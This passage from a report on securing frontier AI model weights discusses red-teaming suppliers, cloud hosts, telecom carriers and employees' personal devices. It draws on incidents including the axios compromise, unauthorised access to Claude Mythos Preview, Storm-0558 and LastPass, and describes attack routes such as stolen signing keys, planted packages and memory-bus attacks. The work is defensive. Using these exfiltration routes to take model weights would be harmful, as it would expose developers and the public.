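5. The hackers took about $1.5 billion. Within minutes, the original code was back on Safe's website.

The FBI attributed the $1.5 billion theft from Bybit to North Korea. Investigators found no sign that the hackers had broken into Bybit's own systems, so a red team could have attacked those systems for months without finding the weakness the hackers used.

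In a well-attributed attack early on 31 March 2026, someone who had taken over a maintainer's account published two altered versions of axios, a free software component that programs use to send and fetch data over the web. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, put its usual downloads at over 100 million a week. The altered versions added a second package that ran automatically on installation, checked the computer's operating system and downloaded a matching backdoor. The package then tried to delete itself and hide evidence of the attack. The backdoor contacted its operators every 60 seconds for instructions.

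The altered versions of axios were available for about three hours. At the usual rate, people would download axios nearly two million times in that period, although many of those downloads would be of older, unaffected versions.

Larsen and colleagues at Google attribute the attack to a group with links to North Korea that mainly steals money. They recognised the backdoor as a new version of one the group had used before, and they found connections to a VPN server from its past operations. Microsoft also attributes the attack to North Korean hackers, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*. This is good evidence about who carried out the attack, but it doesn't show that anyone in the North Korean government ordered it.

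According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated job that helped sign the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran one of the altered versions. The job had access to the signing certificate, which a thief could have used to make a malicious program look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, partly because of when the job loaded it, but replaced it anyway. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or intellectual property.

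OpenAI had made a small mistake in setting up the job, which followed a label that could move between versions of the code instead of naming a fixed version. OpenAI also had no rule that made the job wait before using a newly published package. A one-day delay would have kept the altered axios out. OpenAI then sped up the introduction of such delays, but another attack soon followed through TanStack, a different family of free components. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* set 12 June 2026 as the date for revoking a second certificate.

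### The contractor's access to Mythos Preview

AI developers also depend on outside workers to help train and evaluate their models. In April 2026 one such worker's access gave outsiders a way to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered the model to a limited group of organisations, rather than releasing it to the public, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

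Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced that plan. The story relied on documents and one unnamed person, who also gave the reporters a live demonstration. That person said the group had been using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity purposes. According to beSpacific's partial repost of the article, the person also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

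*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group therefore combined weaknesses at two outside companies, neither of which would have been in scope for an ordinary test of Anthropic.

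Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

None of these reports said that a state was involved. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum could get in, China already had, but he was guessing and offered no evidence. Nor did the reports say that anyone had copied the model's weights. The group could send the model requests and read its answers, which is a much smaller loss than having the weights copied, because Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it discovered it.

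In a separate dispute that June, the White House ordered an end to SK Telecom's access to Mythos over alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Anthropic had given SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, permission to use the model.

A red team could lawfully test much of the route that the forum's members took. Anthropic could create a contractor account, give the testers that account and the details leaked from Mercor, and ask them to find unreleased models. This would show whether contractors' accounts can reach models they don't need. But the testers would have to stay within systems that Anthropic controls, and its statement doesn't make clear who controlled the environment involved. They also couldn't try to recruit a real contractor's employee without the contractor's agreement.

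### Getting suppliers to take part

European financial firms have a legal way to bring suppliers into a test. Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the law behind the bank tests described earlier, generally requires selected firms to test their live systems at least every three years. They must consider outsourced systems as well as their own. If the scope includes a technology supplier, the firm must take the necessary steps to ensure that the supplier takes part, and the firm remains responsible for complying with the law. Article 30 requires contracts for services that support critical functions to oblige the supplier to cooperate in these tests.

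Article 26 also lets the bank and the supplier agree in writing to a pooled test if they expect a test to disrupt services to the supplier's customers outside the financial sector or expose those customers' data. The supplier then hires the outside testers itself, and several of its financial customers take part, with one of them directing the exercise. Each participating firm can count the result as its own test.

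The European Commission makes the directing firm responsible for supplying the documents, monitoring the test and assessing the participants' shared risks, but the other firms keep their own obligations. A joint test is a similar arrangement for firms that use the same supplier within their corporate group, or that belong to one group and share computer systems.

Pooling removes most of the legal obstacle, because the supplier itself signs the contract with the testers. It also spares the supplier a series of separate tests. However, the contract may give the supplier some influence over how hard the testers try to break in. The directing firm and the authority supervise the test, which should limit that influence.

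For tests with several parties, the ECB recommends keeping the number of parties small because the tests become very complex to organise. The firms should depend on the same systems, and one control team should lead. The number of scenarios, the length of the attack and the testers' resources should be in proportion to the number of firms. All the firms must use the same outside testers and the same intelligence firm. Each control team assesses its own risks, then works with the others to look for shared ones, such as a supplier whose failure would harm all the firms.

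A test that involves a supplier is also harder to keep secret. The bank has to tell the supplier about it in confidence, but the ECB counts the supplier's ordinary security staff as part of the blue team, which must not know. Someone senior at the supplier therefore has to keep the test secret from those staff, and the control team needs a way to find out if they spot the attack.

Limiting the parties involved is sensible advice for anyone running such a test, but it means the test will probably include only a few suppliers. A large bank may have hundreds, and a state attacker can target the weakest of them.

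DORA applies to financial firms and their technology suppliers, so it could cover an AI developer if a bank used the developer's model for a critical function. Even then, the testers would be trying to disrupt or manipulate the bank's service and might never look for the model's weights.

### A government test that crossed the boundary

A red team from CISA, the US agency responsible for defending civilian government networks, has crossed from one organisation into others. In CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercises, the team imitates a state attacker without warning the defenders. In 2023 it spent about five months attacking a large federal organisation, whose defenders failed to detect it, and then about three months helping them improve.

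The testers entered one part of the network through an unpatched web server and another through a deceptive email. They found administrators' passwords in a file left behind by a former employee and eventually controlled the organisation's whole Windows network. They then looked for outside networks that the Windows network was set up to trust.

At the first partner organisation, the testers obtained encrypted login data and cracked a weak password for a service account, an account used by a program rather than a person. The account had too few privileges for them to go further there. But the first partner's network had a trust relationship with a second partner's, and the same login let the testers find another service account with extensive privileges. They cracked its password too and got into one of the second partner's computers. To experiment with these connections, they had changed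 firewall rules on one of the original organisation's main servers, and the organisation's monitoring did not detect the change.

CISA wrote that regular assessments rarely test such paths because of network ownership, legal agreements and a lack of openness from vendors. It added that the paths remain valuable to advanced attackers.

CISA did not state whether either partner had agreed to the test, so SILENTSHIELD can't be used as an example of testing by consent. CISA cited a federal law that lets it look for weaknesses in federal systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". Both partners were federal civilian organisations, so that power would presumably cover them, but private red teams have no comparable power.

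### Planting a harmless update

If a supplier won't sign, the client can treat it like the shipping company and assume that an attacker already controls it. The control team picks a product that the organisation trusts, such as its network monitor, and lets the testers install a small, harmless program on the same server with the same permissions. The program contacts the testers' server, as the SolarWinds backdoor contacted the SVR's, and the testers use that connection to try to reach the flag.

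The control team should exempt the testers' planted program from the check on digital signatures. SolarWinds itself signed the altered Orion updates, so they passed that check. Testers have no right to use a supplier's certificate, and if the client's computers reject the program because it lacks the supplier's signature, the client learns almost nothing about how it would cope with a hacked supplier.

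Planted packages can also test how a company builds its software. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described an experiment using names of companies' internal components that nobody had registered on the public sites where programmers download free packages. He registered those names and uploaded packages that reported basic details about any computer that installed them. Systems at more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, fetched the packages. Birsan said that every company he targeted had allowed this kind of testing, through a public reward programme or a private agreement.

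Birsan could use public sites because outsiders had little reason to install packages with those names. Testers imitating the axios attack couldn't do the same, since an altered version of a popular package would reach strangers within minutes. They would have to put the altered version in the client's internal store of approved packages.

| Route | What the client can let testers do | What remains untested |
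|---|---|---|
| Altered update, as at SolarWinds and 3CX | Run a harmless program with the product's permissions | The supplier's build server, and the companies whose software the supplier's staff use |
| Altered website, as at Bybit | Show staff a copy of the site that misdescribes a transaction | The supplier's developers and its cloud account |
| Altered free package, as with axios | Place a harmless package in the internal store | The maintainer's account and the public download site |
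| Contractor's access, as with Mythos Preview | Use a contractor account that the client creates | The contractor's staff, devices and hiring |

These tests are worth doing because a client's own defences can stop an attack that begins at a supplier. The US government's review of SolarWinds found that a firewall blocking Orion servers from connecting to the internet would have neutralised the backdoor, and that some organisations had such a block. A client could use a planted program to test whether its own block works and how quickly it can find every machine with the bad version, which matters when a supplier announces a break-in.

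When Bybit's signers approved the malicious transfer, their hardware devices didn't display it in a readable form. An inexpensive rehearsal with a false transaction would probably have revealed that they had no practical way to check what they were signing.

A planted update can't measure the supplier's own security, and it tests only one product at a time. For an AI developer, the most useful product to start with is probably software that runs on machines with access to the weights. The testers could plant a harmless package there and have it try to send out a large dummy file, to see whether anything stops the transfer and how long it takes someone to ask about it.

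## Cloud hosts and telephone networks

AI developers often keep their weights, and any dummy file planted beside them, on machines rented from a cloud host such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Their staff talk and log in over networks that belong to telephone companies. Cloud hosts and telephone companies serve many other customers from the same equipment, so they don't let one customer's red team attack it, although state attackers have broken into both kinds of company.

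### Who controls what in a rented data centre

Cloud hosts divide security work with their customers. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS is responsible for the buildings, the physical servers and the virtualisation layer, which is the software that splits one physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps their users apart. The customer is responsible for whatever runs inside its virtual machines, including the operating system, the programs and the firewall settings.

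The division of security work between Amazon and its customer depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual machine has to install security updates on it. A customer that rents only file storage leaves the operating system to Amazon but still decides who may open the files and how to encrypt them.

The customer chooses which employees get accounts and what each account can open. The cloud host runs the identity system, which checks each login and confirms the user's identity to the host's other services. A customer can set every permission correctly and still be exposed if an attacker compromises that system.

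### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google allow

All three hosts let customers run penetration tests on their own systems without asking first. They differ more on red-team exercises and on how close a tester may come to the host's equipment.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test of the customer's own systems | No approval needed for listed services | No approval needed on Azure, its main cloud service, since 2017 | No notice needed |
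| Red-team exercise | The customer must submit a request | Allowed under the same rules as a penetration test | No separate rule in its acceptable use policy |
| Other customers' systems | Off limits | Off limits without their permission | Tests must not affect them |
| The host's own systems | Off limits | Mostly off limits, with a few exceptions | Off limits unless the contract expressly allows it |

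Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires the most notice. Customers must submit a request, with a full description of the plan and its risks, before they run red-team exercises, simulated phishing or tests with malicious software. A control team therefore has to tell AWS even about a test it wants to keep secret. AWS also bans customers from testing some services at all. Its *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*, which covers the AWS call-centre service, prohibits all security tests by customers because of the risk of damage.

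Microsoft has the most detailed rules. Testers may not use a password or other secret that isn't theirs, even if it has already leaked publicly. They may not extract data, including model weights, without the owner's permission. They also may not phish Microsoft's staff or use Microsoft's services to phish anyone else, so a red team has to send any deceptive emails to its client's employees from somewhere else.

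The same rules encourage some tests of the barriers between customers. A tester can create two accounts and try to reach one from the other, or try to break out of certain shared containers, which keep one customer's code away from another's. Anyone who succeeds must stop immediately and report it. In its Azure guidance, Microsoft says red teams can't go on to explore the internal network, collect passwords or move to another machine. Microsoft may interrupt an attack even if it is part of a valid test.

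In its *Cloud Security FAQ*, Google asks only that customers keep penetration tests within their own projects. However, Google bans customers from testing its services for vulnerabilities unless their contract expressly permits this. A large AI developer might spend enough on computing to negotiate permission for a deeper test.

### The boundary around rented weights

Suppose an AI developer keeps its weights in a cloud host's storage, loads them onto rented machines to run the model, and keeps the encryption keys in the host's key service. It hires a red team whose goal is to copy a dummy file the size of the weights. The hosts' policies would divide the layers roughly as follows.

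| Layer | Who controls it | May the red team attack it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's employees and their work accounts | Developer | Yes, within the conduct rules |
| Permissions on the stored file and its encryption key | Developer | Yes |
| Operating system and programs on the rented machines | Developer | Yes |
| Virtualisation layer and other barriers between customers | Host | No, apart from the limited tests Microsoft allows |
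| Identity system and its signing keys | Host | No |
| Physical servers and the host's internal network | Host | No |
| Buildings, guards and the host's administrators | Host | No |

Oracle's *Frequently Asked Questions About Cloud Security Testing* explicitly prohibits customers from testing Oracle's facilities, hardware or networks, and from trying to deceive its employees.

The top three layers are worth testing thoroughly, because customers' own mistakes, such as giving too many people access to a file, are a common way into cloud accounts. But an attacker who gets in lower down can bypass much of the developer's security. RAND noted that the weights of frontier models run to terabytes, which should make copying them easier to detect. The developer mostly monitors traffic from its own machines, though, so it might not see someone copying the stored file from the host's side and would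 depend on the host to notice. The thief would also need the encryption key, which in this example is on the host's systems too.

### How Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key

In 2023 a group linked to the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into Microsoft's identity layer. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private security experts, published the fullest public account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

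When someone logs in to Outlook, Microsoft's identity system checks the password and gives their browser a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user. The system signs the token with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature instead of requiring the password again. Anyone who has the signing key can create a token for any user the key covers, without knowing the user's password or having their phone.

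Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped entirely after the process contributed to a large outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams when a key was too old.

The key should have worked only on consumer email. But Microsoft had begun publishing one list of valid keys for both consumer and business accounts without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. The hackers could therefore use the key to open essentially any business mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

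The intruders entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security team had written a custom alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft then offered only with a premium licence. British victims didn't have the more detailed logs, which made it harder for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to check what Microsoft told it.

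The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. If Microsoft had replaced its keys on schedule, the stolen one would no longer have worked. Other large cloud hosts already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The same hackers had access to its corporate network in 2021 through the infected laptop of an engineer at a company it had bought, but Microsoft had no specific evidence connecting the two intrusions.

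A red team working for the State Department could not lawfully have stolen the key, but it could have tested the alert. The control team can give testers a working session in a consenting employee's mailbox, as if they had forged a token, and time how long it takes anyone to notice them reading the mail. An AI developer could run the same test on the storage that holds its dummy weights. Storm-0558 is only known to have used the key to read email, but the security company Wiz concluded that the key could have signed tokens for many other types of application.

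### Salt Typhoon inside the telephone companies

Salt Typhoon is the usual name for a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone and internet companies. According to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*, the hackers had years of access to at least nine American carriers, including Verizon and AT&T. They took records of whom people called, when, for how long and from where, and in some cases intercepted audio and text messages. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance.

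*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by security agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes how such hackers operate. The activity it describes overlaps with Salt Typhoon but may not match it exactly. The hackers take over routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks, and change the settings so they can get back in. They can then have a router send them copies of the traffic passing through it. They also use the private links between a carrier and its customers to enter the customers' networks.

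The agencies linked the activity to at least three Chinese companies that supply the country's military and its Ministry of State Security. They had not seen the hackers use any zero-days. The hackers were succeeding with published flaws, one of which dates from 2018. Breaking into a carrier may therefore take less skill than people would expect for such an important target.

Canada's cyber agency reported that hackers, probably from Salt Typhoon, took over three devices at a Canadian telecoms company in February 2025. They used a flaw that Cisco had disclosed in 2023 and set up at least one device to divert traffic to them. In February 2026, Singapore said that a group called UNC3886 had targeted all four of its major telecoms operators and used a zero-day to get past a firewall. Google's security researchers link UNC3886 to China, although Singapore's government has not named a country.

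A House of Representatives investigation raised a different concern in August 2026. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This shows that traffic could cross the network, but does not establish that the carrier helped the hackers.

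### What a hacked carrier would give a thief

Call records alone would help someone planning to steal weights. They could show which engineers are on call at night, who phones the data centre, and where those people live. An intruder who can listen to calls might also learn how the helpdesk checks an employee's identity.

Text messages are more directly useful to an intruder, because many services text login codes. The carrier can read ordinary texts, and so can an intruder with enough access to its systems. The intruder would usually need the password as well, although some services let users reset it with a texted code. Public reporting on Salt Typhoon is mostly about political espionage, so the theft of login codes is an inference from the access the hackers had.

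Criminals have stolen login codes without breaking into the victim's own carrier. In 2017 thieves emptied German bank accounts after redirecting customers' login texts through Signalling System 7 (SS7), an old protocol that carriers use to route calls and messages to each other's customers. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that a study for CISA warned in 2022 about weaknesses in American networks, including SS7. CISA withheld the study for four years. A former official told him that Salt Typhoon had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but not to get into the carriers.

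A client can't authorise testers to break into its phone carrier's network, and interception law would usually rule out tapping it anyway. But the client can give testers what an intruder in that network would have gained. With an employee's consent, the control team could forward login codes texted to a work phone, and the testers could try them with a password they have already found. If the company uses physical security keys instead of texted codes, the testers should check whether the helpdesk will still send a code to someone who claims to have lost their key.

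The control team can also run a test as if an attacker controlled the carrier's line. It might connect the testers where the line enters the office, on equipment the client owns, to see which internal systems they can reach and whether any traffic between offices is unencrypted. It should first check who owns the router, since carriers often supply one and keep control of it. The test would not show whether the carrier could detect an intruder, or how much the intruder could learn from years of call records.

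### Whether the hosts' own tests fill the gap

Cloud hosts can reasonably reply that they themselves test the layers they bar customers from testing. Microsoft has pointed customers to its own red-team exercises and live penetration tests. Amazon says it rigorously tests its call-centre service, which customers may not test, and refers customers with security requirements to their account managers.

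Testing its own systems has advantages for a host, which can authorise its red team to attack signing keys, internal networks and the barriers between customers. The host can fix what the team finds for every customer at once, and the team knows the systems far better than an outsider would.

Customers learn very little about the results of cloud hosts' red-team tests. Microsoft had been running red teams against its cloud for years before Storm-0558, but a signing key due for retirement in 2021 still worked in 2023. Outsiders don't know whether its red team ever tried to steal a signing key, or whether the team warned managers about old keys and was ignored. A customer that knew only that the red team existed would have been badly misled about this risk.

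Amazon expects customers to rely on its compliance documents when they assess the parts of the cloud it runs. Like other suppliers' audit reports, these are more useful for checking routine controls, such as restricted entry to a data centre, than for judging how well the host would withstand an attack by a state. After the Storm-0558 intrusion, the US Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that the government update the programme it uses to approve cloud services and create a process for special reviews after serious incidents.

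Customers also can't count on hearing about flaws in a host's own infrastructure. The Board found that hosts don't always publish those that need no action from customers. Even a host's account of a known break-in may be wrong. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post saying the key had probably been stolen from a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that the key had been in such a file, but didn't correct the post until March 2024.

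The Board could compare cloud hosts because it interviewed them and got answers that an ordinary customer would not. One of its members, Rob Joyce, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its security. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon. Regulators have scrapped mandatory rules for carriers, and the main proposal now before Congress is a bill for voluntary standards and an optional certificate.

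An AI developer should therefore ask its host more than whether it has a red team. It should ask when the team last tried to steal a key that could unlock the developer's storage, how far it got, what it was forbidden to do, and whether the host would notice a token that its identity system had not issued. A host may refuse to answer, but a developer about to sign a very large contract has some leverage. The developer could also ask for a joint exercise in which the host's red team attacks the lower layers without the developer's defenders knowing. That would come closest to the missing test, though the host would still control how hard its team tried and what it reported.

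### Encrypting weights while they are in use

A developer can also try to depend less on the host. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and as they move between machines, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the virtualisation layer may then be able to read them from memory.

Confidential computing, which some processors and AI chips now offer, is meant to stop a cloud host's administrators from reading a developer's model weights. The hardware isolates a virtual machine from the host's software and encrypts its data in the computer's main memory. Before the weights arrive, the chip signs a record of the software that has started, a step known as attestation. The developer's key server checks the record and releases the decryption key only if the software is the approved version. The host's administrators can still switch the machine off.

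If encryption in use works, it removes much of the danger from a corrupt administrator, a hacked virtualisation layer or another customer who breaks out of a container. It would also limit the damage from a stolen signing key like the one Storm-0558 used, unless the developer's key server accepts tokens from the host's identity system. In that case, an attacker could use a forged token to obtain the decryption key.

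Several other routes would remain. The approved software has to handle the decrypted weights, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it, or gets a malicious update approved, could copy the weights from inside the protected machine. An employee who can change the list of approved software could do the same. The developer also has to trust the chip maker, whose keys authenticate the attestation record.

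Physical access is a particular problem in a rented building. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and showed that an attacker could use them to fake attestation, including for protected work on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD generally treat this kind of physical attack as out of scope for their protections. An intelligence service that recruited a technician at the host might be able to attempt the attack.

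Encryption in use makes a useful new test possible. The developer can buy the same model of server, put it in its own laboratory and let the red team act as a hostile host, with full control of the virtualisation layer and unlimited time with the hardware. The testers then try to extract dummy weights from the protected machine. Nobody else needs to consent, because the developer owns all the equipment. The result would apply to the rented data centre only to the extent that the host uses the same hardware, updates and settings, and the developer would have to rely on attestation and the host's word to confirm that it does.

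## Employees' personal devices, accounts and homes

A developer can let testers do anything to a server it owns, but it doesn't own its engineers' personal phones or home computers, and testers usually have to leave both alone. The phones are in the room when people talk about work, and a home computer may still be logged in to a company account. The hackers who got into 3CX, a phone-software company, started from an employee's personal computer.

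### Why an employer can't sign for its staff

As with servers, consent to a test has to come from whoever controls access to the device. For an engineer's own phone, that is the engineer, even if the company's email app is on it. The company may have the right to delete its emails from the phone, but that doesn't entitle it to look through the phone's other contents.

The engineer can agree to a test, but the agreement doesn't cover much. A home network also carries the traffic of partners, children and guests, and the broadband company may own the router. A private mailbox sits on a provider's servers and holds messages from people who don't know about the test. The engineer's signature might let a tester examine the phone, but not the household's other devices.

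Even an employee's signed consent may not be valid under European data-protection law. Consent must be freely given, and regulators doubt that it can be when an employer asks, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing. The employer usually needs another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in security, and must show that the intrusion is necessary. That is hard to argue for a private phone if a spare one would serve the same purpose.

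Secrecy is another difficulty, because a red team wants its attack to be a surprise but employees may be entitled to advance notice of monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded an engineer's messages, including some to his brother and his fiancée, on a Yahoo account he had set up for work. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in the engineer's favour, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go. The usual compromise is to tell all staff that tests happen and what testers may look at, but not when the tests will take place.

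Employment law varies between countries. German works councils have a say over technology that can monitor staff, and about half of American states restrict employers from demanding passwords to personal accounts. *Cybersecurity Attacks*, a 2020 handbook for red teams by Johann Rehberger, points out that a real intruder can steal and use a European employee's password in the same way as an American's, while a red team may have to treat the two differently. A multinational company may therefore learn least about its offices in the countries with the strictest privacy laws, even though an attacker can start there.

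### GitLab's rules for laptops and homes

GitLab sells software for storing and building code. Its staff work remotely, so nearly every company laptop is in somebody's home. GitLab (2021) explained in a Q&A on its blog that its testers therefore prefer to attack a dummy device or a willing target.

GitLab's public *Red Team Rules of Engagement* are unusually specific. The April 2024 version lets testers attack any GitLab-managed system without asking first, except laptops, which are in scope only if their users have opted in.

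| Subject | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Company laptops whose users have opted in | Home wireless networks and any non-GitLab machine in the home |
| Deceptive messages | Work email, Slack and GitLab's own issue tracker | Personal email and social networks |
| Phone calls | None | Any call meant to deceive an employee |
| Cameras and microphones | Only with the owner's explicit permission | All other use |
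| Passwords and login tokens | Any that testers find on systems GitLab manages | Anything that isn't strictly work-related and managed or owned by GitLab |
| Browsing history | None | Any employee's |

On a volunteer's laptop, testers may install a backdoor, take company passwords and use them to reach other systems. When the operation ends, they tell the volunteer, share their logs and keep the person's name out of the final report. Nobody faces discipline or a worse appraisal because testers got into their laptop. If a volunteer drops out later, the testers delete any data they took from the laptop.

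GitLab's red-team rules used to exclude laptops completely. Moberly (2023), in *Adjust Red Team rules of engagement to include GitLab-managed laptops*, explained that the exclusion dated from a time when the company had no software to manage or monitor them, so there was little point in testing whether it could detect an attack. By October 2023 it had software for both. Moberly also listed four companies, including LastPass and Okta, that attackers had entered through staff laptops.

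GitLab revised the rules in October 2025 (Moberly, 2025, *Refresh Red Team rules of engagement*). A later edit by Ablett, *Minor Red Team handbook clarifications*, removed the link to the opt-in form from the team's main page. On its *Red Team* page, GitLab now invites employees who want to be hacked to get in touch, so the opt-in programme may still be running. The list of things the team "will not" do was still in the rules after Ablett's edit, though individual items may have changed.

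### Operation Triangulation

In June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that someone had put spyware on the iPhones of several dozen of its employees. Eugene Kaspersky (2023), in *A matter of triangulation*, wrote that the targets included both middle and top management. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attackers sent an iMessage that the phone's owner couldn't see, with a malicious attachment.
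2. The phone processed the attachment automatically, so the owner didn't have to tap on anything.
3. The attachment exploited a series of flaws in Apple's software and hardware, four of them zero-days, to take full control of the phone.
4. The spyware could then copy saved passwords, track the phone's location and record through its microphone.

The spyware disappeared when the phone restarted, so the attackers had to send the message again. The oldest traces Kaspersky found dated from 2019.

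Kaspersky (2023) reports that its researchers discovered the attack while monitoring the company's office Wi-Fi. If the phones had used only home networks and mobile data, the company would probably have seen no unusual traffic.

Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed American intelligence the same day. SecurityWeek reported that the FSB described thousands of infected phones, including some belonging to diplomats from NATO countries, China, Israel and Syria, but released no technical details. The FSB also suggested that Apple had helped. Apple denied ever helping a government break into iPhones, and the US National Security Agency declined to comment, according to Fortune (2023). Kaspersky didn't name a culprit and, TechSpot reported, couldn't verify whether its case and the FSB's were connected.

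The cost and skill involved strongly suggest a state, but the public evidence doesn't establish which one. As an intelligence service, the FSB also has an obvious interest in blaming the United States.

A commercial red team couldn't reproduce this attack. The flaws alone would probably cost millions of dollars, and the testers would need every phone owner's consent. They could still test whether someone can bring a phone near secret work. If a developer bans phones from the room where engineers discuss how they protect the weights, a tester could carry one in, without recording anything, and see whether anyone objects.

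### Job offers, private messages and home routers

People looking for a new job usually hide the search from their employer. North Korean hackers exploit this by posing as recruiters on LinkedIn, where the employer can't see the conversation.

According to the FBI and Japan's police, a hacker posing as a recruiter contacted an employee of Ginco, a Japanese company that makes software for managing cryptocurrency, in March 2024. The hacker sent a link to malicious code, presented as a pre-employment test, and the employee copied it to a personal account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In May the hackers used stolen session data to impersonate the employee and enter Ginco's internal communications system. They then probably altered a transfer requested by one of Ginco's customers, the exchange DMM Bitcoin, which lost about $308 million.

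GitLab's threat-intelligence team has tracked and disrupted similar hackers, Feehs and Bollinger write in a post about "Contagious Interview", a North Korean campaign of fake job interviews aimed at programmers. Yet under the rules above, GitLab's own red team couldn't send an employee such an offer through LinkedIn. It could send one to a work address, but few recruiters would write there, and that alone might make a sensible employee suspicious.

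Attackers also use calls for this kind of deception. In 2025 the security company Huntress described an attack it attributed to North Korean hackers, who first approached an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation on Telegram. They led the employee to a video meeting with deepfakes of the foundation's executives. When the employee's microphone didn't work, the participants recommended downloading a supposed fix.

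Russian hackers have targeted private messaging accounts. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, lets people link a second device to their account by scanning a QR code. In February 2025 Google's security researchers reported that hackers aligned with Russia were disguising these codes as invitations to group chats. Anyone who scanned one linked the hackers' device to their account, which let the hackers receive each new message as it arrived without breaking Signal's encryption or infecting the phone. In March 2026 the Dutch intelligence services warned of a worldwide Russian campaign against the Signal and WhatsApp accounts of officials and soldiers, in which hackers sometimes posed as Signal's support service.

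Many people discuss work on messaging apps such as Signal, even where company policy forbids it. A client can set up a work-owned Signal account for a volunteer and have testers send it a fake invitation. This test would show whether the volunteer recognises the trick, but not how much confidential material is in other employees' private chats.

An attacker can also start with the home router. In 2022 Lumen, an American network company, described malware called ZuoRAT that infected routers in homes and small offices, then used them to reach computers on the same network. Lumen thought a state might be responsible but didn't establish which.

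### From a home computer to LastPass's backups

The clearest public account of attackers reaching a company's secrets through a personal device concerns LastPass, which makes a password manager. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined LastPass's British company about £1.2 million over two break-ins in August 2022. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) doesn't attribute the break-ins to a state or anyone else, and leaves open whether the same attackers carried out both.

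The first intrusion began on a developer's company laptop. The intruder copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which contained an encrypted key to the backups of LastPass's customer database. To use it, the intruder also needed a decryption key and an access key for the Amazon storage that held the backups. LastPass believed the encrypted key was safe because the decryption key was only in the password vaults of four senior employees.

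On 12 August an intruder broke into the home computer of one of those four. The engineer was running an old version of Plex, a media-streaming program, and the intruder exploited a publicly known flaw in it to install a keylogger. The keylogger recorded the engineer's master password, which opened both their personal and work vaults because the engineer had linked them, as LastPass staff commonly did.

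LastPass also required a one-time code at login. The intruder got around this by stealing a cookie, a small file in the browser that marked the computer as trusted. The engineer's work vault contained both missing keys. LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August, but the intruder copied the contents of the vault again on 20 August. By 22 September they had taken the customer database, including the email addresses of 1.6 million people in Britain. They also took customers' encrypted password vaults.

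An automatic alert about the storage went off on 15 October. It went to a mailing list made up mostly of staff at a sister company, and people were confused about who should investigate. LastPass's security team didn't hear about it for 18 days.

LastPass required a company laptop to enter its internal network remotely, but staff could open their work vaults in a web browser on any computer, and one of those vaults held the keys to the backups. The ICO concluded that limiting senior staff to company devices would have significantly reduced the risk but not eliminated it, because the first break-in had started on a company laptop.

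### A personal browser profile at Okta

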